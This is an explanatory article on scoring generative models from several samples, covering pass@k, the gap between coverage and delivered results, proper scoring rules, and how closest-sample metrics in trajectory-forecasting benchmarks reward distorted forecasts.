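# How to Score AI Systems on Several Samples When No Oracle Picks the Best One

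## What a score over several samples measures

A generative model is a computer program that defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input, such as a question, a programming task or a few seconds of recorded traffic. To produce an output, the model draws from this distribution at random, so two runs on the same input can give different outputs. Each draw is a sample. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as implicitly encoding a distribution over possible answers to a question. Weather services do something similar when they run a forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions.

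A single run is partly luck, so people who evaluate such models often draw several samples per input and reduce them to one number. If the model writes programs or solves equations, they have only a check that marks each sample right or wrong. If it makes forecasts, they can usually compare the samples only with the one outcome that happened. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review of methods for predicting how people move, notes that a metric ought to compare the whole predicted distribution with the true one, but the data contain only a single sample from the true distribution.

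Below, n is the number of samples the evaluator draws, and k is the number a score is based on. The score may take the best of the k samples or, in stricter tests, require all k to succeed.

### Four questions

A score over several samples can measure how good a typical sample is, whether any of k samples succeeds, how good the finished system's output is, or whether the whole set matches the real uncertainty about the outcome. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

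The typical sample is the easiest to measure, by averaging the error or the rate of correct answers over the samples. For tasks with a right answer, researchers call this average pass@1. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining automatic checkers, describes the corresponding baseline as returning the first response without repeated sampling or checking, which is what a user who asks once gets.

An oracle best-of-k score measures how well a system does when an oracle, a chooser that sees the true answer, picks the best of k samples. When each sample is either right or wrong, the score is the share of tasks on which at least one of the k samples is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call this share coverage in *Large Language Monkeys*. Coverage never falls as k grows, because adding samples cannot remove a correct one.

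A deployed system has no oracle, so it relies on a selector, which is whatever picks the delivered output without seeing the true answer. The selector may be a majority vote among the samples, a reward model (a second model trained to rate outputs), a suite of software tests or a person. Delivered performance is the quality of the output the system delivers with its actual selector, and the selection gap is coverage minus delivered performance at the same k. The same tool can serve as a selector or an oracle. For example, a test suite that the developer can run before choosing an output is a selector, but the hidden tests that determine the final grade are an oracle if the evaluator uses them to choose.

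Three studies report all the numbers needed to see the gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems and tried selecting samples by the model's own average log-probability for each. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and treated the most common answer as the one delivered. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 nano attempt 500 real software repairs eight times each, and used language-model critics and pairwise comparisons to choose the patch.

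| Study | k | One sample | Delivered | Coverage | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 33.0 |
| Bay and Yearick | 256 | about 27% | 45% | 88% | 43 |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 2.6 |

The rows do not rank the systems, because the tasks, models and selectors all differ. But they do show how far coverage can be from delivered results. In the last two rows, the mathematics model is 9 points ahead on coverage and 31 points behind on delivered results. Brown and colleagues point out that where a checker can verify every sample, as a proof checker does for formal mathematics, a gain in coverage is a gain in delivered results. Without such a checker, coverage is an upper bound on delivered results.

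A model can also do better than another on a typical sample but worse on the best of k. Suppose one model solves every task with probability 0.3 on each attempt, while another always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second is better with one attempt, 40% against 30%. With ten attempts, it still covers 40%, while the first covers 97%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which examines reinforcement learning on checkable answers, recommends reporting results from one sample up to 256 because pass@1 and coverage at large budgets can move in opposite directions.

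None of these figures measures whether the samples occur in the right proportions. A set of a hundred forecasts can contain one that is nearly perfect even if the share of forecasts predicting each outcome is far from that outcome's true probability.

### What pass@k and minADE compute

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. If independent attempts at a task each succeed with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the task contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in ten scores 65% on it at k = 10. Chen and colleagues interpreted pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. They contrasted this setting with an autocomplete tool, which must show the user one completion and has no tests to run.

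Research on self-driving cars uses the same idea but measures distance instead of pass or fail. A trajectory model predicts several possible paths for a car or a pedestrian, and the evaluator compares them with the one recorded path. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) gives six as the typical number of predicted paths. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance between the recorded endpoint and the closest predicted endpoint. To compute the minimum average displacement error (minADE), the evaluator averages the distance between predicted and recorded positions over all time steps of each path, then takes the lowest average. Both measures are then averaged over all the recorded cases. Many of these models output a fixed set of paths rather than random draws, so the "samples" may already be chosen to differ from one another.

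Papers define minADE differently. *LANet* (2025), following the convention of the Argoverse 2 driving benchmark, selects the path whose endpoint is closest and reports that path's average error as minADE, even if another path had a lower average. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (2026) selects the best of 16 candidates separately for each metric, so a model's minADE and minFDE may describe two different paths. It also warns that a valid manoeuvre may count as an error because each prediction is compared with only one logged drive.

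That warning gives the best reason for scoring the closest path. If a driver could reasonably have gone either way, it seems harsh to penalize a model for including the way not taken. But a closest-path score ignores how far off the other five paths were and, unless the benchmark adds a separate term for confidence, what probability the model gave each of them. Knoche and colleagues therefore object that such metrics do not directly evaluate the predictive distribution.

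### Scoring rules and honesty

Statisticians have a separate tool for judging a whole distribution. A scoring rule is a function that takes a predicted distribution P and the outcome y that occurred, and returns a penalty S(P, y). Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty that the forecast P incurs when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give, the rule is proper if

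S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q: no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q, so that no other forecast even ties.

Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise, which reverses the inequality, while most later work treats them as penalties. From here on, lower is better unless a quantity is plainly a reward, such as accuracy or coverage.

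As a running example, drivers at a junction turn left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and nothing visible beforehand shows which way a given driver will turn. Given an approaching car, a model draws k guesses. For now, we suppose that it outputs a probability f of "left" instead.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 to penalise such a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting the event as 1 and its absence as 0. If the driver turns left the penalty is (1 − f)², and if right, f². On average it comes to

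0.8(1 − f)² + 0.2f² = (f − 0.8)² + 0.16.

The squared term is zero only at f = 0.8, so the Brier score is strictly proper here. The average penalty is 0.16 for the true forecast, 0.20 for certainty about "left", and 0.25 for an even split. No forecaster can remove the 0.16, because it comes from the junction's unpredictability.

In this sense, "honesty is the best policy", as Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) put it in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.8 expects the lowest penalty if she announces 0.8, so she gains nothing by sounding surer than she is or by hedging. The rule can be applied once the outcome is known, and nobody needs to know it in advance.

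On a single left turn, the overconfident forecaster gets a penalty of 0 and the honest one gets 0.04. Honesty has the advantage only on average, which is why Waghmare and Ziegel compare forecasters by their mean score over many cases. They add that although any strictly proper rule ranks the true distribution first, two such rules can rank a pair of flawed forecasters in opposite orders, however much data there is. In practice every candidate is imperfect, so the choice of rule still matters.

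### Why accuracy rewards always guessing "left"

Now let the model give one guess at the junction, drawn at random, and score the guess 1 if correct and 0 if not. If it guesses "left" with probability f, its expected accuracy is

0.8f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.2 + 0.6f.

This increases until f = 1. A model that exactly reproduces the behaviour of real drivers, with f = 0.8, is right 68% of the time. A model that always guesses "left" is right 80% of the time, although it misrepresents how drivers behave. Averaging accuracy over more guesses makes the score less noisy but does not fix this problem, since each guess has the same expected score. The problem therefore arises even without an oracle. Scoring only the best of k guesses changes the incentive, and for k above 2 it favours guesses spread more evenly than the real turns.

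The accuracy of a random guess amounts to what Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, which is the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. They show that this score is improper despite its intuitive appeal, because it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the outcomes they already think most likely.

Accuracy can be a proper score if one applies it only to the most probable outcome in the model's full distribution. Gneiting and Raftery list this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. At the junction, every f above one half leads to the guess "left" and earns 0.8 on average, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 score the same as the true probability. Parry and colleagues explain this more generally: any decision problem yields a proper rule if one scores each forecast by the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were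 true. Under such a rule, no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, but the rule may not penalize errors that leave the decision unchanged.

The same arithmetic applies in training. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among options, notes that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is greatest when the model puts all its probability on one option. It therefore subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave to the option it sampled. At the junction, where "left" is correct with probability 0.8 and the model gives it probability f, a guess of "left" then earns 0.8 − f on average and a guess of "right" earns f − 0.8. Training favours "left" when f is below 0.8, "right" when f is above 0.8, and neither when they are equal. In expectation, training follows the gradient of the Brier score, up to a constant factor. This method requires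 the model's probabilities, which are often unavailable for long texts or for systems that return only samples. A scoring rule must then use the samples themselves, as the energy score does when the distance between outputs can be measured.

### Uncertain outcomes and right answers

Whether any of this is a fault depends on the task. At the junction, the outcome is uncertain given everything the model can see, and a planner in another car needs to know about the one driver in five who turns right, so the model should aim to match the distribution. The same is true of forecasts of weather and world events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses five different proper rules to train language models to forecast world events.

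A language model can be used to imitate a population, for instance to simulate the answers to a survey. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) note in *Sample What You Say* that such sampling has no correct answer to check, because every outcome with positive probability is a valid draw. The samples have to be judged by how often each outcome appears. When they asked a small Qwen model to toss a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, it gave heads a probability of 0.678, an error that no single toss would have exposed.

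Unlike the junction, 17 × 24 has only one right answer, so the true distribution over answers has all its mass on 408. If a model returns 408 on four attempts out of five, the other answer is a mistake rather than an expression of real uncertainty about arithmetic. The incentive to concentrate on one answer, which is harmful at the junction, is desirable here as long as the answer is right. Programming tasks are a little less strict, because many different programs may pass. But no particular mixture of correct programs is the true one, so a model that always writes the same correct program is no worse unless someone wanted variety.

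Some tasks have a right answer that the input does not determine. Puri and colleagues built one by removing relevant paragraphs from a set of reading questions, so that each question still has one correct answer but the remaining text may not be enough to identify it. Medical diagnosis is often like this. In one of their examples, a model gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. A clinician can use those probabilities to decide which tests to order, and a proper scoring rule can score them once the diagnosis is known. If the system may give only one diagnosis and the evaluator marks it right or wrong, the best strategy is to answer tuberculosis every time rather than in four cases out of ten.

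## How scoring the closest sample distorts the forecast it rewards

A model that gets a single guess at the junction has its best expected accuracy if it always guesses "left". Suppose instead that it makes k independent guesses, each "left" with probability f, and that the evaluator counts a success if any guess matches the driver's turn. The model then fails only when all k guesses name the wrong direction, which happens with probability

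0.8(1 − f)^k + 0.2f^k.

For k of 2 or more, this failure rate has a single lowest point. Setting its slope to zero gives

f / (1 − f) = (0.8 / 0.2)^(1/(k − 1)).

So the best odds of guessing "left" are the true odds, 4 to 1, raised to the power 1/(k − 1). With two guesses the power is 1, so the best odds are the true odds. With three it is one half, so the best odds are 2 to 1. As k grows, the power falls towards zero and the best odds approach 1 to 1.

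| k | Best-scoring f | Success rate at that f | Success rate at the true f = 0.8 | Accuracy of one draw at the best-scoring f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 91.1% | 89.1% | 60.0% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 98.8% | 94.8% | 54.1% |

At k = 6, nearly all of the honest model's failures are right turns. All six of its guesses are "left" 26% of the time, and it then misses any driver who turns right. Guessing "right" more often would catch many of these drivers and miss few who turn left, since at least one of the six guesses would still almost always be "left". Even tossing a fair coin for each of the six guesses, regardless of the road, succeeds 98.4% of the time, well ahead of the model that uses the true odds. But a single draw from the flattened forecast matches the driver's actual turn 54% of the time, compared with 68% for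 the honest forecast.

At k = 2 the failure rate is 0.8(1 − f)² + 0.2f², which is the expected Brier score of the forecast f, so best-of-two is strictly proper here as well. *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score* (Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull, 2024) shows that the same pattern holds for any two-outcome event, with the closest-sample error strictly proper only at k = 2. With one sample, the best forecast puts all the probability on the more likely outcome. With three or more, it lies between the truth and an even split, unless the truth is already even. The paper uses this case to show that the average of the one or two smallest errors among k predicted paths is an improper score.

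### Two guesses and three outcomes

It would be convenient if evaluators could simply fix k at 2, but the result does not survive a third outcome. Let a driver turn left with probability 0.7, go straight with probability 0.2 and turn right with probability 0.1. If the model guesses outcome i with probability q_i, two guesses both miss with probability

0.7(1 − q₁)² + 0.2(1 − q₂)² + 0.1(1 − q₃)².

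The failure rate is lowest at q = (7/9, 2/9, 0). At that point, shifting a little probability between "left" and "straight" leaves it unchanged to first order, and shifting any to "right" raises it. The model that gives "right" zero probability succeeds 74.4% of the time, against 72.8% for the model with the true probabilities.

The full Brier score for three outcomes also penalises the probability a forecast gave to each outcome that did not happen. Best-of-two contains only the term for the outcome that did. The omission is harmless when there are only two outcomes, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other, but with three the score does not depend on how the forecast divided the remaining probability between the other two.

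As the number of guesses k grows, the probability that the best-scoring forecast gives the right turn rises past its true value. At k = 3 the best-scoring forecast is about 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, which still understates the right turn. At k = 6 it is about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22, which more than doubles the right turn's true probability. The same score can therefore erase a rare outcome or exaggerate it, depending on how many guesses the evaluator chose to allow.

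### Distances and very many samples

A predicted path or position can be nearly correct, unlike a predicted left or right turn. Suppose each output is a point in d dimensions and the penalty is the distance from the outcome to the closest sample, raised to the power r, so r = 1 gives plain distance and r = 2 gives squared distance. Let p(y) be the true density of outcomes at y, and g(y) the density from which the model draws its samples.

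A small ball of radius ρ around y contains any given sample with probability of about g(y)Vρ^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With k samples, one of them probably falls in the ball once kg(y)Vρ^d reaches about 1, so the closest sample typically lies at a distance of about (kg(y)V)^(−1/d). Raising this to the power r and averaging over outcomes gives an expected penalty proportional to

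k^(−r/d) ∫ p(y) g(y)^(−r/d) dy.

The number of samples now stands outside the integral, so it no longer affects which g is best. At the best g, moving a sliver of probability from one place to another must leave the integral unchanged. This requires p(y)g(y)^(−r/d − 1) to have the same value everywhere, which means

g(y) ∝ p(y)^(d/(d + r)).

Because the power is below 1, the best-scoring density is flatter than the true one, too low where outcomes are common and too high where they are rare. The flattening is severe in one dimension and fades as d grows. The junction is the extreme case because its outcomes are separate, with no distances between them. Such outcomes behave like d = 0, where the power is zero and every possible outcome gets the same share.

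For plain distance in one dimension, the power is one half, so the best density is the square root of the true one, rescaled to integrate to 1. Thiede and Brahma had found this square root earlier, in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (2019), and stated it for outputs of any dimension. Their proof covers one dimension, for a smooth density on a bounded range and a large number of samples. It divides the range into small bins, shows that the expected closest distance within a bin is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples there, and then finds the best allocation of samples to bins. A closing note extends the result to any dimension and any distance measure for which the expected closest distance among k samples shrinks locally like 1/k. In d dimensions, plain distance shrinks like k^(−1/d), so it meets this condition only at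 d = 1, while squared distance meets it at d = 2. Where the condition fails, the square root is the wrong power. For the plain distance between two endpoints on a map, for instance, the power is two thirds.

Their one-dimensional experiment agrees with the formula. They drew 50,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution, then drew 256 samples at a time from versions of that distribution raised to different powers. The closest-sample error was lowest at a power of 0.5. They also trained a small neural network on this error, using a target with two peaks and 128 samples. Squaring the learned density cut its Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) from the truth from 0.128 to 0.019. This shows that a model trained on a closest-sample error can end up with the flattened distribution. However, the network got stuck in poor solutions unless they began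 with few samples and raised the number gradually.

For plain distance in ten dimensions, the formula gives a power of 10/11, or about 0.91. But they report that the best power in their ten-dimensional experiment was also close to 0.5, even with few samples, which they call surprising. The one-dimensional proof does not support this lower figure. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the square root is safe to use only where the 1/k condition holds.

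For a Gaussian forecast, raising the density to a power below 1 leaves the centre alone and widens the spread. If the true standard deviation is σ in every direction, the best-scoring one under squared distance is

σ√(1 + 2/d).

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) derive this limit for traffic simulators in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*. These simulators model how one car follows another, with random variation in the driver's behaviour, so repeated runs give different paths. An analyst fits the simulator by choosing settings that make its runs match recorded drives, and one way to do this is to score only the closest run. In one dimension, the limiting spread is √3 times the true spread, or 73% too wide. Their numerical optimum is 1.731 to 1.732 times the true spread with between 10,000 and 100,000 samples. The excess falls to about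 10% in ten dimensions and 0.08% in 1,200.

With very many samples, the score also can no longer distinguish between forecasts. Shahroudi and colleagues prove that the closest-sample error tends to zero for every forecast whose range of possible outputs covers the range of true outcomes. Their experiments matched the proof, using up to about 28,000 samples from several one-dimensional forecasts, including one with the wrong centre and one that was far too wide.

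### Few samples in many dimensions

Closest-sample scores can either reward or penalize a model for spreading its guesses widely. Zhou and colleagues reject a best-of-k statistic for validation because a wider set of runs is more likely to contain an unusually close one. But a wider set also puts most of its samples further away, and with few samples this can outweigh the better chance of a close one.

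Two samples in one dimension are enough to show it. Let the truth be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let the forecast have the same centre and standard deviation s. The smaller of two squared distances is half their sum minus half the gap between them. Averaging over samples and outcomes gives

σ² + s² − (2/π)s√(s² + 2σ²),

which is lowest at s ≈ 0.545σ. So the best-scoring forecast has little more than half the true spread. Two guesses were exactly right at the junction, where a miss is a miss. Here a wild guess costs more than a near one, and two samples give too little chance of a lucky hit to pay for it. The best spread reaches roughly the true value at about five samples and then overshoots towards the 73% excess.

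With enough samples, a forecast that is too narrow gets a worse closest-sample score than one with the true spread. In *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, Shahroudi and Kull compared two such forecasts on simulated paths that vary along a single line. With 50 samples, the closest-endpoint error at the last step was 0.020 for the true spread and 0.029 for the narrower one. With 300 samples, the errors were 0.004 and 0.008.

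More dimensions push the crossing to far larger k. The squared distance between a sample x and an outcome y, both measured from the common centre, is

|y|² + |x|² − 2x·y.

In many dimensions |y|² is close to dσ² and |x|² is close to ds² for almost every draw. The samples therefore differ mainly in x·y, which measures how far a sample happens to lean towards the outcome. Its standard deviation is about sσ√d, and the largest of k such draws lies roughly √(2 ln k) standard deviations above zero. The closest sample then has a squared distance of about

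dσ² + ds² − 2sσ√(2d ln k),

and the spread that minimises it is

s ≈ σ√(2 ln k / d).

The term ds² is the error that spreading out adds to every sample, in all d directions. The last term is the reduction in error from scoring only the sample that happens to land closest. This reduction comes only from the direction of the outcome and grows very slowly with k. The formula gives about a quarter of the true spread with 20 samples in 100 dimensions, and about a ninth with 2,000 samples in 1,200 dimensions. At k = 1 it gives zero, since there are no other samples to choose from.

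This is a rule of thumb for cases where 2 ln k is well below d, and it runs somewhat high when k is small. For example, the largest of 20 standard normal draws averages 1.87, not the 2.45 given by √(2 ln k). Calculations by Zhou and colleagues for Gaussian forecasts support the rule's dependence on k. They computed the best-scoring spread for 35 values of k between 10 and 2,000, in 1, 10, 100 and 1,200 dimensions, and a straight line in √(ln k) fitted better than either alternative they tried. In 1,200 dimensions, the best spread rose by over 130% over that range. The rule of thumb predicts a rise of 82%, or about 123% if the exact average of the largest draw replaces √(2 ln k).

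The 0.08% excess in the limit of endless samples is therefore irrelevant for long paths, because an evaluator with a few thousand samples is nowhere near that limit. In practice, the best-scoring spread starts far below the true spread and changes with k. Zhou and colleagues prove that it cannot fall as k grows, provided that the benefit of one extra sample increases with the forecast's spread. In their numerical checks, this condition held throughout in ten or more dimensions but only in places in one dimension, where the computed optimum still rose with k. Increasing k therefore changes the quantity being estimated, whereas adding samples to an ordinary average only makes the estimate less noisy.

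### Paths that behave as if they had fewer dimensions

A path with 600 recorded positions on a map has 1,200 coordinates, but they do not vary independently. If two drivers differ only in speed, a single number determines the difference between their paths at every time step. Samples then lie along a curve in the 1,200-dimensional space, and covering a curve takes far fewer samples than covering the space around it.

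The calculation above shows how to count the dimensions that matter. Rotate the coordinates so that the variation along each axis is uncorrelated with the rest, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along these axes. If the forecast has the right shape and only its overall scale is free, the same steps lead to the same formula with d replaced by

d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The effective dimension equals the ordinary number of dimensions when all the variances are equal, and is close to 1 when one is much larger than the rest. A long random walk, in which each position is the last one plus an independent step, has an effective dimension of 1.5 however many steps it takes, because the early steps shift all later positions. The ordinary number of dimensions matters again only when the samples are so dense that the distance to the closest one is comparable to the small variations.

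This may explain a result that Thiede and Brahma got on real traffic. They trained a model on the closest of 100 predicted paths for cars on a stretch of I-80, each path consisting of three positions over 4.8 seconds. They then looked for the power of the predicted density that gave the highest likelihood to what the cars really did. The best single power for all three positions was 2.00, which is the power that undoes a square-root distortion. With six coordinates, the d/(d + r) formula gives a power of only about 1.17. But cars on a highway differ mostly in speed, and with one effective dimension the formula also gives 2. Errors in the model could have contributed too, since sharpening raises the likelihood when the predictions are too spread out. For pedestrians, they used an existing model trained on a combination of the closest-sample error and another objective. The best powers were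 2.50 and 1.63 at the first two time steps. At the third the power fell below 1, and they concluded that the model had not learned the distribution well enough for the correction to make sense.

Zhou and colleagues tested this directly on longer paths. They generated drives from a car-following simulator whose random acceleration had a known intensity of 0.47, then fitted the intensity by the closest-run criterion, repeating this 50 times for each number of runs. The median estimate was 0.13 with 20 runs, 0.19 with 500 and 0.24 with 2,000. It rose with every increase in the number of runs but stayed well below 0.47. Because the intensity is a variance, the estimated standard deviation was about 52% of the true value with 20 runs and 71% with 2,000.

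Those figures are lower than we would expect if best-of-k rewarded spraying. They are also higher than the rule of thumb predicts when it counts every time step. With d = 1,200, it gives 7% of the true spread at 20 runs and 11% at 2,000. An effective dimension of about 20 to 30 would match the simulations much better. That is plausible because the simulated driver keeps correcting the gap to the car ahead, so a deviation lasts for a while and then fades. Some of the shortfall, however, comes from fitting to a single observed drive. Fits using the energy score, a strictly proper alternative, also came out low under those conditions, with medians of 0.35 to 0.38.

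Some tests can fail to reveal this distortion. In a second simulator, the random element was the time gap that the driver tries to keep, drawn from a range whose lower end the researchers fixed at its true value. Widening the range therefore also raised the average gap, so matching the average path was enough to find the width, and all the criteria they compared returned about 0.73, the correct width. When they let both ends move but held the average gap at its true value, scoring the closest of 2,000 runs gave a median width of 0.57. Recovering the right setting in a test may therefore be weak evidence that a score handles spread correctly. An earlier study by Zhou and colleagues had recommended the closest-run criterion after it recovered known settings almost perfectly, but that study used a fixed number of runs and a list of candidate values that included the true ones.

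### Averaging all the errors

An evaluator who distrusts the closest sample might average the errors of all k samples instead. The average does not depend on k, apart from noise, but it treats every bit of spread as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues show that the expected squared distance between a random sample and the outcome is

|μ − μ₀|² + V + V₀,

where μ and μ₀ are the means of the forecast and the truth, and V and V₀ are their total variances. Nobody can reduce V₀. The forecast scores best by putting its mean in the right place and setting its own variance V to zero.

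Suppose that at the junction a left turn takes the car 10 metres to the left and a right turn takes it 10 metres to the right. The mean is 6 metres to the left, where no car ever goes. A model that predicts this point every time still scores better than one that reproduces the real turns, with an expected squared error of 64 instead of 128.

Plain distance has the same flaw in a milder form. Shahroudi and colleagues prove that the average displacement error is improper by comparing Gaussian forecasts that share the correct centre. A forecast with no spread has an expected error of 0.80σ at each step, lower than the true distribution's 1.13σ. For two separate turns, plain distance at least selects one of them, and the best single prediction is a left turn, as it was for accuracy.

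In the first simulator, the average-error criterion gave a median intensity of exactly zero at every number of runs from 20 to 2,000, which removes all randomness from the model. Averaging the paths before measuring the error does not help either, because the variance V then drops out of the formula and the score does not measure spread. With this score, the estimates scattered widely around a median of about 0.27 at the larger numbers of runs.

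Zhou and colleagues also fitted the simulator to real drives, in which 11 people followed a lead car through the same speed programme up to 12 times each. They held out one drive at a time and checked how often the recorded gap between the cars fell inside the simulator's 90% band. It fell inside 0.1% of the time after fitting by average error and 34% after fitting by the closest run. The closest-run fits had 56% of the variation seen between repeated drives. The simulator's own limitations account for part of this, since even the energy-score fits reached only 74%. Still, none of these scores produced the surplus spread expected in the many-sample limit.

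## Closest-sample metrics in trajectory forecasting benchmarks

A traffic recording contains only one future per scene, so averaging the error over all predicted paths penalises a model for predicting plausible paths the driver did not take. Scoring only the closest path removes that penalty. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, give this reason for the field's choice of metrics. They also object to likelihood as a metric because, with one recorded future, it gives a model no credit for plausible paths that did not occur.

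Their objection holds for a single scene but not for a large dataset, because other cars at similar junctions turn right. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster loses slightly to one who is certain of "left" each time a car turns left, but more than makes up for it on the right turns. Having only one recorded future per scene is therefore a reason to score many scenes, but it does not require scoring the closest path.

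The closest-path error began as a training loss. Shahroudi and colleagues describe how researchers added a term called the variety loss to the main objective of their generative models. The model draws k paths, and only the one closest to the recording contributes to this loss. The other paths aren't penalized for being different, which stops the model from settling on one average path. Later papers reported the same quantity as a test result, under the names minADE and minFDE. In training, it was usually combined with other loss terms that could limit its effect, but a leaderboard has no such terms.

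The metrics now influence training too. Knoche and colleagues describe models that output exactly six paths, with a training loss that counts only the path closest to the true one. This method, called winner-takes-all, matches the definition of minFDE almost exactly.

### What Argoverse 2 and Waymo measure

Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset are large collections of recorded driving with public leaderboards. For each road user, a model submits up to six paths, with a probability or confidence for each. Argoverse 2 ranks models mainly by Brier-minFDE, which is

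D + (1 − p)²,

where D is the endpoint error of the closest path in metres, as in plain minFDE, and p is the probability that the model gave to that path.

Both benchmarks also report a miss rate, the share of road users for whom no predicted endpoint falls inside a window around the recorded endpoint. In Argoverse 2 the window is a circle with a 2-metre radius. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the direction of travel, and its size depends on the road user's speed.

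Waymo's main metric, soft mAP (mean average precision), comes from object detection. The evaluator pools the predictions for all road users and sorts them by confidence. For each road user, the most confident path that ends inside the window is a hit, any path that ends outside it is a false alarm, and further paths that end inside it do not count. Plain mAP treats those extra paths as false alarms too. The evaluator then moves down the list, tracking precision, the share of counted predictions that are hits, and recall, the share of road users with a hit. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. The evaluator computes it separately for groups such as straight, left-turning and stationary road users, then averages the results.

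MinFDE and miss rate can favour different sets of predictions. Suppose a model may submit two endpoints. In 98% of cases the car stops at a uniformly random point along a 3.6-metre stretch of lane, and in the other 2% it stops at a point 10 metres to the side. If the model puts one endpoint in the middle of the stretch and the other at the side point, every car stops within 2 metres of a prediction, so the miss rate is zero and the average minFDE is 0.88 metres. If it instead puts both endpoints on the stretch, a quarter of the way in from each end, the average minFDE falls to 0.64 metres, but the miss rate rises to 2% because the model misses every car that goes to the side.

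The conflict is large in practice. Knoche and colleagues derived two sets of six paths from the same forecasts of one trained model and tested both on Waymo. The set chosen for distance had a minFDE of 1.03 metres and a soft mAP of 0.16, while the set chosen for windows had 1.33 metres and 0.50. Many Waymo entrants therefore generate 64 candidate paths and delete those close to a more confident one, which raises soft mAP and usually worsens minFDE.

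### Probabilities attached to the paths

Brier-minFDE and soft mAP both use the model's confidence in its paths, but neither rewards honest probabilities in general.

Hold the six paths fixed, and let w_i be the true probability that path i turns out to be the closest. If the model reports probabilities p_i that sum to 1, the second term of Brier-minFDE averages

w₁(1 − p₁)² + w₂(1 − p₂)² + … + w₆(1 − p₆)².

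This is the same expression as the failure rate of two random guesses, so with more than two paths, reporting the true probabilities usually doesn't give the lowest average penalty. For example, suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The best report is 5/7 for the first path, 2/7 for the second and zero for the other four, even though one of those four is closest 30% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.44, compared with 0.51 for reporting the true probabilities.

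Using the full Brier score over all six paths would fix the second term for a given set of paths but leave the distance term unchanged. The two terms also have different units. A model that gives the closest path zero probability is penalized only as much as it would be for one extra metre of distance.

In soft mAP, the confidences need not sum to 1, and only their order matters, so squaring every confidence would not change a model's score. The metric therefore rewards a model for giving higher confidence to the predictions that are more likely to be hits, but does not measure whether predictions with a confidence of 0.9 come true 90% of the time or 50%.

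### How other scores change the rankings

An improper score might still rank real models correctly if their flaws are small or similar. Shahroudi and colleagues tested this on ETH/UCY, a set of five pedestrian scenes that is also the main benchmark in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*. They combined three pretrained models with three ways of producing samples: ordinary random draws; quasi-Monte Carlo draws, which cover the range of random inputs more evenly; and NPSN, a network that learns which inputs to use. They compared minADE with the energy score, a strictly proper score that credits a model for the distance between its samples. Each cell below gives minADE and then the energy score, averaged over the five scenes. Lower is better for both.

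| Model | Random draws | Quasi-Monte Carlo | NPSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.96 |
| PECNet | 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.87 |
| SGCN | 0.35 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.21 / 0.76 |

Replacing random draws with NPSN cuts STGCNN's minADE by 38% and lifts it from last place to joint second among the nine combinations. Its energy score improves by only 2%, which leaves it eighth. SGCN with random draws is seventh on minADE but third on the energy score. The evidence for a reversal at the top of the ranking is weaker. SGCN with NPSN has the lowest minADE in every scene, while SGCN with quasi-Monte Carlo draws has the better energy score in three of the five, by only 0.01 to 0.03. It is clearer that most of NPSN's apparent gain disappears under the energy score. NPSN may still be useful, because the energy score treats its samples as random draws when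 they are a chosen set.

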